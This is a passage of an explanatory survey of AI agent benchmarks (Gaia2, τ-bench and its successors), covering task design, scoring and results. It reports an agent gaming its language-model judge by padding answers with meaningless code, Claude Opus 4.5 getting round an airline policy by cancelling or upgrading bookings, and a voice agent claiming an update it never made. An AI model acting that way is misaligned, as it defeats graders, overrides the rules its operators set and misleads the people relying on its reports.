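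The language model judge can be fooled. An agent trained with an early version of the verifier learned to fill its answers with meaningless pieces of code, which the judge accepted. Adding a check on the style of messages stopped this.

### The seven abilities

Gaia2 has 1,120 tasks. Of these, 800 are original, with 160 for each of five abilities:

- Execution tasks require a series of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact who is 24 or younger.
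- Search tasks require only reading and an answer, such as the city where most of the user's friends live. They are the closest to GAIA.
- Ambiguity tasks are impossible, contradictory or open to several readings. The agent might have to schedule yoga at 6 p.m. on six days when the calendar has a conflict.
- Adaptability tasks change after the agent has acted. The agent might arrange a property viewing with a friend, who then suggests a different property or time.
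- Time tasks have deadlines within a five-minute period. The agent might ask the user's colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

The other 320 tasks reuse a mixed set of 160 original tasks in two ways. In the Noise version, tools fail at random 10% of the time, their descriptions change, and about ten irrelevant events arrive per minute. In the Agent2Agent version, other agents control the apps, and the main agent has to send them requests.

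The ambiguity tasks are easier than handling ambiguity in real life because the instructions tell the agent to report problems. In the yoga task, for example, the user asks to hear about conflicts. The run ends when the agent reports the problem, so the user never replies. These tasks therefore measure whether an agent detects a conflict when told to look for one, but not whether it interrupts at the right time when the user hasn't asked, or how it handles the reply.

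The table gives the average success rate, in percent, for four models that Froger and colleagues tested in September 2025. All four ran in the same scaffold, which makes one tool call at a time.

| Ability | Tasks | GPT-5 (high reasoning) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 160 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 39.2 | 34.2 |
| Search | 160 | 79.6 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 36.0 |
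| Ambiguity | 160 | 51.9 | 24.2 | 18.1 | 8.3 |
| Adaptability | 160 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 24.0 |
| Time | 160 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| Noise | 160 | 35.4 | 27.7 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Agent2Agent | 160 | 17.9 | 27.9 | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Average | 1,120 | 42.1 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 |

Human annotators could solve every task. They took longer than the models, partly because they had to use the platform's interface rather than a real phone.

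GPT-5 had the highest average score but failed every Time task, mainly because it was too slow. When the researchers counted each action as taking one second, however long the model really took, GPT-5's score on these tasks rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Long reasoning helps an agent choose the right action but can make it miss the deadline. Speed was only part of the problem, though, since both models still failed most of the Time tasks when it no longer mattered.

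Slowness can lower scores on other tasks too. *ARE* reports that GPT-5's scores fell by about 10 points on Execution and 20 on Search when each task had a 30-minute limit.

The low Noise scores are mostly due to the difficulty of the underlying tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 31.2% on the same 160 tasks without noise. With the default noise, it scored 27.7% in the main test and 23.8% in a separate one, roughly 4 to 7 points lower. With the highest level of noise, its score fell to 8.1%.

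Agent2Agent scores depend on both the model in charge and the models it works with. Teams made up only of Claude Sonnet 4 agents solved 29.3% of the tasks, while teams made up only of agents running Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, solved 8.5%. Mixed teams solved between 16% and 18%, whichever model was in charge.

Small differences in the table mean little because most of these scores have a published standard error of about 2 points. That matches the pooled formula, which treats the 480 runs (160 tasks, three runs each) as independent. Grouping the runs by task could raise the standard errors to nearly 4 points. The 2-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on Adaptability is well within that uncertainty, but the 28-point gap on Ambiguity is far outside it.

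### Gaia2 results in 2026

Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* is a poor guide to current models. Its newest entry dates from September 30, 2025, and GPT-5 still leads with 42.1%. Later papers have tested newer models, but none of their scores are directly comparable with Meta's.

In August 2026, Caciolai and colleagues tested seven models on the Search, Execution, Adaptability and Ambiguity tasks, in English and in machine translations into ten other languages. Difficulty increased in that order in every language, with Ambiguity still the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest-scoring of the three proprietary models, had a pass@3 of 62.2%. This isn't comparable to GPT-5's 42.1%, which is an average success rate and includes the Time tasks.

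Every model scored lower in languages other than English, by 8.8 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 18.4 points (a small Qwen model). The gap is only partly a failure of robustness, since the researchers attribute 55% of it to the agents, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the verifier. Extra attempts didn't help most agents much, because they failed the same translated tasks every time.

The scaffold affected scores here as well. Kimi 2.6 scored almost zero in OpenClaw, the scaffold that the other six models used, so the researchers tested it in a different one.

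*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested the same agents on GAIA's public questions and on 128 Gaia2 tasks covering Execution, Search, Adaptability and Time. Its results suggest that a design that helps on GAIA may not help on Gaia2. With Gemini 3 Flash, a single agent scored 69.1% on GAIA and 46.9% on Gaia2. AOrchestra, a system in which a lead agent divides the work among helpers, scored higher on GAIA (76.4%) but lower on Gaia2 (39.8%).

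The drop on Gaia2 is only nine tasks, so it could be due to chance. A plausible cause is that the lead agent in AOrchestra can change the plan only after a helper has finished, and by then a new message may have made the helper's work useless. AutoAgents, a system that fixes its plan and team before starting, gives stronger evidence for this explanation. It solved none of the Adaptability tasks with any of the three models that Feng and colleagues tried.

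Feng and colleagues built a system in which helpers can stop partway and ask the lead agent for a new goal or different tools. It had the highest average on both benchmarks with all three models, reaching 55.5% on Gaia2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Time tasks remained difficult, with a best score of 37.5% from the same system using Gemini 3 Flash. That score has a margin of error of about 17 points because there were only 32 tasks.

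### GAIA and Gaia2 compared

Gaia2 tests more realistic actions than GAIA but uses less realistic information. GAIA uses real web pages, including their clutter and contradictions. Gaia2's simulated phones contain generated text, and Froger and colleagues list inconsistencies that they did not fix. For example, the times of messages may not fit the owner's calendar, and a photo mentioned in a message may not exist. However, Gaia2 tests whether an agent can send messages, meet deadlines and react to replies, which an assistant on a real phone must do and GAIA does not test.

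Gaia2 is easier to repeat because the same starting state and random seed always produce the same simulated world, but its scores can still change over time. The clock runs while the model responds, so faster servers at the provider could raise scores on the Time tasks without any change to the model. Replacing the language model that judges messages could also shift scores, although this risk looks small. When Caciolai and colleagues switched from Llama 3.3 to a newer judge, the two judges agreed on almost every run.

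A correct answer in GAIA shows that the agent found or remembered the right fact, since the answers are specific enough that a lucky guess is unlikely. A pass in Gaia2 usually shows more, namely that the agent made the required changes in an acceptable order and made no others. The absence of unwanted changes may be the most useful evidence for someone deciding whether to let an agent use their email account.

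Failures are harder to interpret in both benchmarks. A GAIA agent may fail because a page has disappeared, and a Gaia2 agent may fail because it used a different app that would have suited the user just as well. Neither tests whether an agent can follow a company's rules while a customer argues with it. Even in Gaia2, users only send messages written in advance.

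## Simulated customer service: τ-bench

The customer in τ-bench replies to the agent, unlike the users in Gaia2, and the agent must follow a company's written rules. Sierra, which sells customer service agents to businesses, released the benchmark in June 2024 with 115 tasks in an online shop ("retail") and 50 at an airline.

### Databases, tools, rules and customers

The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 kinds of product and 1,000 orders. The airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent calls tools, which are short Python functions, and sees only as much of the database as they return. Read tools look something up, such as the contents of an order. Write tools change the database, for example by cancelling an order. The shop has seven write tools and the airline has six. A few other tools do neither, including a calculator and one that transfers the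 customer to a human colleague.

The retail policy is close to what a shopper would expect. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. Customers can cancel or change a pending order, and they can return or exchange items from a delivered one. Before making any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. Less obviously, the agent can exchange items from an order only once, so it has to find out everything the customer wants to exchange before it acts.

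The airline policy has more rules, and many of them depend on each other. An ordinary member flying economy gets one free checked bag, while a gold member gets three. Whether a customer may cancel depends on when they booked, which cabin they chose, whether they have insurance and why they want to cancel.

The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, the return tool rejects an order that has not arrived yet. But no tool checks whether the customer said yes, so the agent has to follow that rule on its own.

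The simulated user gets a private instruction that specifies an identity, a request, some preferences and sometimes a mood. It receives the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. GPT-4 simulated the user in the original experiments.

### Writing tasks with one right outcome

A final-state check is fair only if a task has exactly one correct end state. Yao and colleagues designed the database structure, tools and policies by hand, then used GPT-4 to help write the code that filled the databases. They also wrote each task by hand, including the customer's instruction and the actions that change the database in a correct solution.

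The hard part was writing instructions that allowed only one correct outcome. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a lamp for a cheaper one and the shop stocks three cheaper lamps. An agent could reasonably choose any of them, but only one would match the answer key. Yao and colleagues ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each task, read the conversation and added any missing details to the instruction. They repeated this until they could see only one possible outcome under the policy. The 40 or more runs of each retail task were a further check, because a very low success rate could mean that the task was faulty rather than hard.

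This method finds an ambiguity only if it causes the test model to make an error. If GPT-4 Turbo always happened to choose the same lamp as the annotator, the ambiguity would go unnoticed until another model chose differently. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), who adapted the benchmark into Japanese as *J-tau*, judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid even after earlier revisions. In some cases, the customer has several payment cards and the instruction doesn't specify which to use, so even a perfect agent has to guess.

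### The Mei Davis task

In one retail task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, whose order has arrived. The instruction gives her name and zip code and describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest version of each. She is supposed to make both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers the one that saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save her.

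The agent has to find out everything else. It finds her account from her name and zip code, then looks through her orders for the one with these items. The order shows that she paid $54.04 for the bottle. To price the exchange, the agent has to look up every available version of the pet bed and the office chair, pick the cheapest of each and add up the price differences, which come to $41.64. It also has to apply a rule Mei doesn't know: the shop will accept a return or an exchange on a delivered order, but not both.

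The return saves more, so the correct result is a single change to the database, a return of the bottle with the refund going to Mei's credit card. The agent must also tell her both figures, 54.04 and 41.64. The task has one right outcome because Mei prefers the larger saving; otherwise, an agent could justify either the return or the exchange.

An agent that makes the exchange first will fail, because the shop then no longer accepts the bottle. But an agent that overlooks the rule can still end up with the right database if it happens to start with the return, because the tool then rejects the order when the agent tries the exchange.

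### The two-part reward

The reward for a run is the product of two parts, each of which is 0 or 1:

reward = (final database is correct) × (required information is in the agent's messages)

For the first part, the scoring program applies the recorded write actions to a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's final database. The order and number of the agent's lookups don't affect this comparison. For the second part, the program searches the agent's messages for the required text, in this case "54.04" and "41.64". If a task requires no particular information, the second part is always 1.

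An agent that returns Mei's bottle but mentions only the $54.04 gets 1 × 0 = 0. An agent that gives both figures but exchanges the chair gets 0 × 1 = 0.

Neither part checks whether the agent asked for confirmation. If the agent returns the bottle before telling Mei, then gives her both figures, the reward is still 1. Yao and colleagues therefore treat a reward of 1 as necessary but not sufficient for a successful run.

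The text search has a similar weakness. It would pass an agent that mixed up the two savings and fail one that rounded them to $54 and $42. The scoring is crude, but it is repeatable, takes little compute, and needs no judgment from a person or another language model.

### The first results

GPT-4o had the best results in June 2024, with an average success rate of 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 20% and 11%, respectively. GPT-4o's pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

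Yao and colleagues read 36 failed retail runs by GPT-4o and sorted them by cause. In just over half, the agent reasoned incorrectly about the database and gave a tool the wrong details, such as the ID of the wrong product, or gave the customer wrong information. An agent would fail this way in Mei's task if it missed the cheapest office chair.

In about a quarter of the failed runs, the agent made the wrong decision under the policy. For instance, it might exchange one item as soon as the customer mentions it and then be unable to exchange a second. In the remaining fifth or so, the agent resolved only part of the request. For example, it may complete two of a customer's three tasks because it loses track of the third over a long conversation.

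So the retail tasks mostly tested careful lookup and the ability to keep track of several requests. A second experiment supports this. Yao and colleagues deleted the policy text from the agent's instructions and left the tools in place. GPT-4o's success rate fell by only about 4 points in retail, but at the airline it fell from 33.2% to about 11%. (The starting figure is slightly lower than the 35.2% in the main results.)

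This is probably because common sense and the tool descriptions cover most of the shop's rules. But an agent cannot guess airline rules such as how many bags a gold member may check in economy, or that a booking can include only one travel certificate. The airline score is therefore the better measure of whether an agent can apply unfamiliar rules. The shop's rules still mattered in some tasks, as the wrong decisions among the 36 failures show.

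### The simulated customer's mistakes

Yao and colleagues name several weaknesses of the simulated user. Its instruction may still be ambiguous, and it lacks background knowledge that a real customer would have. The language model playing it may also reason or calculate badly, or forget part of its instruction in a long conversation. They reply that real customers are imperfect too, so a good agent should be able to cope.

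The reply is persuasive for some mistakes. Real customers forget details and misread prices, and an agent that repeats the details before acting will catch some of these errors. But other mistakes leave the agent no way to succeed. If the simulated Mei hears both figures and then chooses the exchange, an agent that does as she asks will fail, although a real shop would be satisfied. The reply also assumes that simulated customers go wrong in roughly the same ways as real ones, which only experiments with people can test.

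### Scores since 2024

Scores rose quickly after the release. A copy of the project's old leaderboard on ecosyste.ms lists the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 46.0% on the airline tasks, with a pass^2 of 32.6%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 88.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the τ²-bench version of the retail tasks. In February 2026, it reported 91.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and listed four other models at scores from 82.0% (GPT-5.2) to 88.9%.

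Anthropic's figures are averages over five runs, so the headline score no longer includes pass^k, the measure of reliability that τ-bench introduced. An average of 91.9% is compatible with a pass^5 anywhere from 66% to 92%.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks in Anthropic's table of τ²-bench results (67.9% in a footnote to the overall summary table), about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 70%. Part of the reason was that Opus 4.5 kept finding ways around the policy, which forbids changes to basic economy reservations, when the correct response in the answer key was to refuse. In some runs, it cancelled the reservation and booked a new one. In others, it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed, and then changed the flights.

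Anthropic corrected these tasks and others with faulty setups or grading. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had tied on the original version, but on the corrected one they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections are public, but Anthropic made them after studying its own models' failures, so it may have missed faults that mainly affect other developers' models. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes when the policy explicitly ruled out every way of making a change.

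Anthropic advised against comparing models on the airline tasks, and it left them out of its February report because the benchmark's maintainers had not yet adopted the fixes. Of the two original domains, the report included only retail, where the policy text had mattered least to GPT-4o. According to the Systems Analysis wiki, the maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 under the name τ³-bench and marked the original software as outdated.

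*J-tau* provides the most useful recent comparison because it tested many models under the same conditions. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over three runs of the English tasks, published in October 2026. The benchmark's own scoring rule excludes runs that end in a technical error, such as an empty reply from the agent, while the stricter rule counts them as failures.

| Model | Retail, own rule | Retail, stricter rule | Airline, own rule | Airline, stricter rule |
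|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.3 | 88.9 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.0 | 85.7 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.5 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 72.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 87.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.7 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3 | 50.9 | 93.3 | 28.7 |

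Under the stricter rule, the tasks still separate small models from large ones but no longer rank the large ones sensibly. The top six retail scores span about 8 points, or nine of the 114 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a proprietary OpenAI model from 2026, comes fifth, below an open model with only 27 billion parameters.

Faulty tasks cause many of the remaining failures in the airline domain. Yano and colleagues repaired six airline tasks and left 41 unmodified. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% in English on the unmodified tasks and 27.8% on the original versions of the other six, so those six produced about two thirds of its failures. A stronger model could gain at most 5 points on the 41 unmodified tasks, or about two tasks.

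*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a small model designed to run on personal devices, gives another sign that the tasks have become too easy. At four levels of reasoning effort, the model scored between 77.0% and 79.0% on the airline tasks and between 86.0% and 88.4% on the retail tasks, with no clear trend. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, its score rose from 69.7% at the lowest level to 93.0% at the highest. Either extra reasoning doesn't help with the customer service tasks, or the model already solves nearly all the tasks where extra reasoning could help.

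Some organizations have stopped using the airline tasks to rank models. Princeton University has paused updates to its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard to concentrate on measuring reliability. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to the firms that host models, continuously runs the τ²-bench version of the tasks to compare those hosts. It chose the benchmark because even weak models do fairly well on it, so a drop in the score probably indicates a problem with the host. On November 20, 2026, the highest-scoring model in OpenRouter's results was GPT-5.1, then about a year old, with 80.0%.

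### Why scores from different reports don't compare

A τ-bench score depends on the simulated user as well as the agent. Wizwand's *Agentic Tasks on Tau2 Retail*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-5.1 at 78.1% when GPT-4.1 simulates the customer and at 73.6% when GPT-5.1 does. The score of HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, a much smaller model, falls from 71.6% to 67.2% with the same change. Either drop alone could be noise, but their similar size suggests that the change of simulated customer caused both. The drops, about 4.5 points each, are larger than the 3-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5.

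Prompts differ too. For its Opus 4.5 report, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 play the customer and added instructions to address mistakes Claude was known to make with the standard prompt. This is a reasonable way to measure how well Claude can do the job, but the result isn't comparable with results from models given only the standard prompt.

Even an unchanged prompt can affect models differently. The standard prompt tells the model to write its output in JSON, a data format for programs. On the retail tasks that Yano and colleagues translated but did not otherwise change, Kimi-K3 scored 84.2% in English and 47.5% in Japanese. In Japanese, it often followed the formatting instruction too literally and sent the customer JSON instead of a normal reply, which counted as a failure. The low score is therefore a poor measure of how well Kimi-K3 serves Japanese customers, and Yano and colleagues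 plan to remove the instruction.

Two scores may not cover the same tasks. The original retail set has 115 tasks, *J-tau* used 114, and Meta used 110 for *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Opus 4.5 scored almost 18 points higher on the corrected airline tasks, a bigger difference than that between most pairs of current models. The 26 tasks that Rabanser and colleagues kept are a third version of the airline domain.

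Scoring rules also vary. Meta's success checks cover the quality of the agent's communication as well as the database, so a run that passes under the original reward could fail under Meta's.

The treatment of technical errors had the largest effect. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model in the table, has the highest airline score under the benchmark's own rule, 93.3%, and the lowest under the stricter one, 28.7%. It ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply. The software treated these as infrastructure faults and excluded them, so the 93.3% covers only the other 75 runs. Counting the excluded runs as failures would by itself reduce the score to about 47%. The rest of the drop probably comes from retries, since the software allows up to three after an error.

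The scores under the two rules also come from separate sets of runs. Kimi-K3's airline score is 7 points higher under the stricter rule, although counting more runs as failures can't raise the score for a given set of runs. Two tests of one model by the same team can therefore differ by this much, even when each averages three runs of every task.

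## Later service simulations: users with tools, document searches and voice calls

In τ-bench, the customer has no tools, the rules fit in the agent's instructions, and every message arrives as clean text. Sierra has since published three simulations that each drop one of these simplifications. τ²-bench (June 2025) gives the customer tools, τ-Knowledge (March 2026) spreads the rules over hundreds of documents, and τ-Voice (March 2026) replaces typing with phone calls. According to Victor Barres's news page, Sierra released the last two on March 18, 2026 as part of τ³-bench, along with corrected versions of the older tasks.

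Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement says the new designs draw on the company's experience deploying customer service agents. That experience helps Sierra know where real calls go wrong, but selling such agents also gives it a commercial reason to publish tests on which unassisted models do badly. However, the code is open, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has run all three simulations itself.

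### A customer who has to fix a phone

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates technical support at a phone company. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, including one that enables roaming on a customer's line. The customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone, including ones that switch off airplane mode, reinsert the SIM card and run a speed test.

The agent and the customer cannot see or operate each other's half, but the two halves affect each other. For example, data works abroad only if the agent enables roaming on the line and the customer turns it on in the phone's settings. The two act on a shared world, each sees only part of it, and they share a single reward. This setup is called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process.

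In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent finds his account and asks about airplane mode and signal bars. John's status check reveals both faults, but he mentions only what the agent asked about. The agent has him turn off airplane mode, but the signal doesn't return. John doesn't report that the phone fails to recognize the SIM card until the agent asks about it. He then takes the card out and puts it back in, and the signal returns.

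A program assembled these tasks from parts that each contain one fault, the code that causes it, the tool calls that fix it, and a check that the fix worked. The faults fall into 15 groups, and a task contains at most one from each group. This produced 2,285 valid tasks, from which the researchers chose 114 with two to nine faults each. The program verified that the problem in each task persists until every fix is in place.

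This method avoids much of the ambiguity in handwritten tasks because it is easy to tell whether a phone works. Unlike τ-bench's final-state check, the scoring tests only conditions such as whether the phone has service, so an agent can pass even if it makes the customer change several settings that did not need changing.

### How tools constrain the simulated user

The language model playing John uses a tool to check what his phone is doing and reports the result, so it doesn't have to imagine the phone's state. Its instructions allow it to use a tool only when the agent asks it to, and to take one action at a time. This leaves the model fewer chances to make something up.

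Barres and colleagues had annotators check conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. The table shows the simulated user's errors. A critical error prevents the agent from completing the task.

| Domain | Conversations | All errors | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47 (47%) | 13 (13%) |
| Retail | 50 | 20 (40%) | 6 (12%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 8 (16%) | 3 (6%) |

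In all eight telecom errors, the customer ended the conversation as if the agent had already transferred the call to a human. The lower total is good evidence that tools help. The evidence on critical errors is weaker, because a difference between six and three in 50 conversations could easily be due to chance.

### Working alone and guiding a user

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. To find out how much of the difficulty came from the customer, Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks with no customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and control of both sets of tools. Working alone raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points and that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by 25.

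Most of that difference probably comes from the difficulty of guiding someone through a repair. But the solo agent's summary also specified what would count as success, which a customer may not explain at the start, and the simulated user caused some of the failures in the runs with a customer.

In another version, the agent still had to work with the customer but received the full list of tool calls that would solve the problem. Scores rose again, so diagnosis also caused some failures. Agents working with a customer almost always failed tasks that needed more than seven actions, and agents working alone did badly on them too.

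The customer's personality also affected agents' performance. Agents generally did better with a 41-year-old office administrator than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. Oddly, customers with no assigned personality were about as hard to help as the librarian, or harder.

The telecom tasks are now too easy for current models. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* listed JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1%, or one failure in 114 tasks. A simulated user with a 6% critical error rate would limit even a perfect agent to about 94%, so either the simulated user has improved or the 6% estimate, which came from 50 conversations, was too high. The high scores show that models can follow a troubleshooting guide with a cooperative customer. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explicitly model the gap in understanding between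 an expert and a novice.

### Rules and tools hidden in documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates customer support at a bank with 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in total. The documents cover products, such as savings accounts and credit cards, and internal procedures, such as how to replace a stolen card or when a customer may close an account.

The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so to use one, the agent has to find the right procedure, read the tool's name and inputs there, and call it. The average task requires information from 18.6 documents and between nine and ten tool calls.

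A customer who has lost a wallet may ask the agent to freeze a card when the bank's rules require cancelling it. The rules also interact. Another customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so an agent that files the dispute first will fail even if it handles each request correctly.

In the first tests, GPT-5.2 had the best average, 25.5%. When the researchers put exactly the necessary documents in the agent's instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 39.7%. These averages come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much searching lowers the score. The table compares each model's own scores, in percent. All five models used high reasoning settings, and in the last column they searched the documents through a command line.

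| Model | Necessary documents provided | Agent searches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7 | 25.5 |

Having to search for documents lowered scores by 7 to 18 points. But even when given the right documents, the best model failed about 60% of the time, so better search alone would not fix most failures. The models also had trouble applying the rules, ordering actions and keeping track of the account.

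Providing only the necessary documents also spares the agent from reading irrelevant ones. When Shi and colleagues put the entire document collection in the instructions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at only about 12%. Both had scored about 33% with the necessary documents alone. The necessary information was available both times, so the irrelevant documents must have caused much of the drop.

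The researchers used language models to sort the failed runs by cause. In about 23%, the agent searched inefficiently or made an unjustified assumption. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents considered only credit cards. In about 4%, the agent accepted a claim it should have checked. One customer claimed that the bank had approved all of his disputes and asked for the money. Many agents paid, although the system had just shown them that a dispute was still under review.

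### Banking scores since March 2026

Shi and colleagues ran each of the 97 banking tasks four times, so pass^4 is the share of tasks the agent solved every time. The best pass^4 with search was 13.4%, or 13 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 26.8% when it had the necessary documents.

By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had raised the average to 37.4% and pass^4 to 20.6%, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. These figures imply that it solved 20 tasks every time and succeeded in about a fifth of its runs on the other 77. It also made about half as many searches as GPT-5.2 (9.1 per task versus 19.4), mostly because its queries were more specific.

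Sierra says the pass^4 result is more than double the launch figure, which it gives as 9.3%. That figure is probably for the version of GPT-5.2 with the highest average, whereas the 13.4% came from the same model with a different search method. Measured from 13.4%, the increase is about 50%. The two starting figures differ by only four tasks, so on a benchmark of this size a few tasks can change pass^4 considerably.

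In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The scores differ by less than one task, so the three are effectively tied. The best average score has doubled in under a year.

Real company documents may be harder to use than the simulated ones. Language models wrote the simulated documents from a single structured database, and the researchers designed the process to prevent accidental conflicts. A real bank may have outdated pages that contradict newer ones, and an agent would have to work out which to trust. The simulated customers seem fairly dependable, since reviewers found critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations.

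### The same tasks over the phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania et al., 2026) turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls. A language model writes the caller's words, and speech software reads them aloud. The clean version uses American accents over a compressed phone line, with no background noise or interruptions. The realistic version adds other accents, street noise, coughs and brief gaps in the audio. The caller also interrupts, says "mm-hmm" while the agent is talking, and says things like "hold on" to other people.

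The caller and the agent exchange audio in slices of a fifth of a second, so both can speak at once. The simulation can pause between slices without changing what the agent hears, so a capable but slow language model can play the caller.

With text, GPT-5 averaged 85% on these tasks, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, averaged 54%. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of three voice agents released between December 2025 and February 2026. The researchers tested the separate effects of noise, accents and interruptions only on the retail tasks.

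| Tasks and conditions | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, clean | 31 | 49 | 51 |
| All tasks, realistic | 26 | 35 | 38 |
| Retail, clean | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| Retail, noise and gaps only | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| Retail, accents only | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| Retail, interruptions and other sounds only | 33 | 57 | 52 |
| Retail, realistic | 30 | 45 | 39 |

The gap between 85% and 51% is due partly to speech and partly to reasoning. GPT-5 could reason as long as it needed, whereas a voice agent has to answer within a second or so. The best voice result on clean calls is only 3 points below GPT-4.1's result, which suggests that weaker reasoning explains much of the gap. The drop from clean to realistic calls better measures the effect of bad audio, because it compares each voice agent with itself.

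The effect of accents varied the most between agents. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by only 1, so a company's choice between them might depend on its callers' accents. Ray and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive because the accents are synthetic. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, such as xAI's agent doing slightly better with interruptions than without them.

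### Why a misheard name can ruin a call

A retail agent has to identify the customer before it can do anything else. In a text chat, it can copy the customer's email address, but on the phone it has to hear every character correctly, because a search with one wrong letter finds no account. Without the account, the agent can't find the order or make the exchange, so the run earns no credit, however well the agent would have handled the rest.

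An agent that hears each character correctly 98% of the time will get a 20-character address entirely right only about two thirds of the time (0.98^20). The agents had instructions to ask callers to spell the address, which should help, but they still misheard letters or failed to combine corrections from several parts of the conversation. Companies could reduce this problem by recognizing the caller's phone number or accepting keypad entry, so the benchmark may overstate the problem for those that do.

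Two annotators studied 91 failed calls, chosen from tasks that agents had solved under easier conditions. They attributed the first critical error to faulty reasoning by the agent in 29 calls and to mishearing in 26. In 12 others, the agent made something up. One agent told the caller that it had updated a shipping address but never used the tool to do so. The simulated caller was responsible for 14 of the 91 failures, including 9 of the 43 under clean conditions. Ray and colleagues are right that most of the errors were the agents' own, but the simulated caller caused enough failures to lower the scores noticeably.

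The success rates also don't show how differently the calls would feel to a customer. OpenAI's agent responded to every caller but also reacted to nearly every cough, "mm-hmm" and remark to someone else. Google's agent failed to answer almost a third of the caller's turns. xAI's agent interrupted 84 times per 100 turns. A real caller might hang up on any of them, but the simulated caller is unusually patient and has a perfect memory.

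### Voice scores since March 2026

Voice agents have improved quickly. Sierra's *τ-voice*, published in May 2026, lists OpenAI's August 2025 model at 30% and xAI's April 2026 model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, at 67%. Sierra attributes most of the xAI model's 29-point lead over the previous best to its ability to reason before acting.

Artificial Analysis independently tested the same model and got a lower figure, 52.1%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The 15-point gap is probably too large to be chance, which suggests that the settings or the simulated caller differed.

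In October 2026, Riley reported on the technology news site SiliconANGLE that newer results from Artificial Analysis were 74.5% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 and 71.6% for Grok Voice 3.0. If the test still has 278 tasks, the difference is about eight tasks, too few to establish which agent is better.

These results are not directly comparable with those from March. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* now uses version 2.0 of τ-Voice, and GPT-Live-1 runs with extra instructions and a different setting for the simulated caller. GPT-Live-1 also passes the reasoning and tool calls to a second model, GPT-6 Astra, so its score reflects both models. Even so, the best voice agents are now probably much closer to the 85% that GPT-5 scored with text.

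### Simulations from other groups

Sierra's designs leave some kinds of failure largely untested. The retail policy in τ²-bench forbids an agent from helping a customer with anything that concerns another customer. But reading out another customer's address would not change the database, so a check of its final state could not detect the breach. Detecting it would require checking what the agent disclosed.

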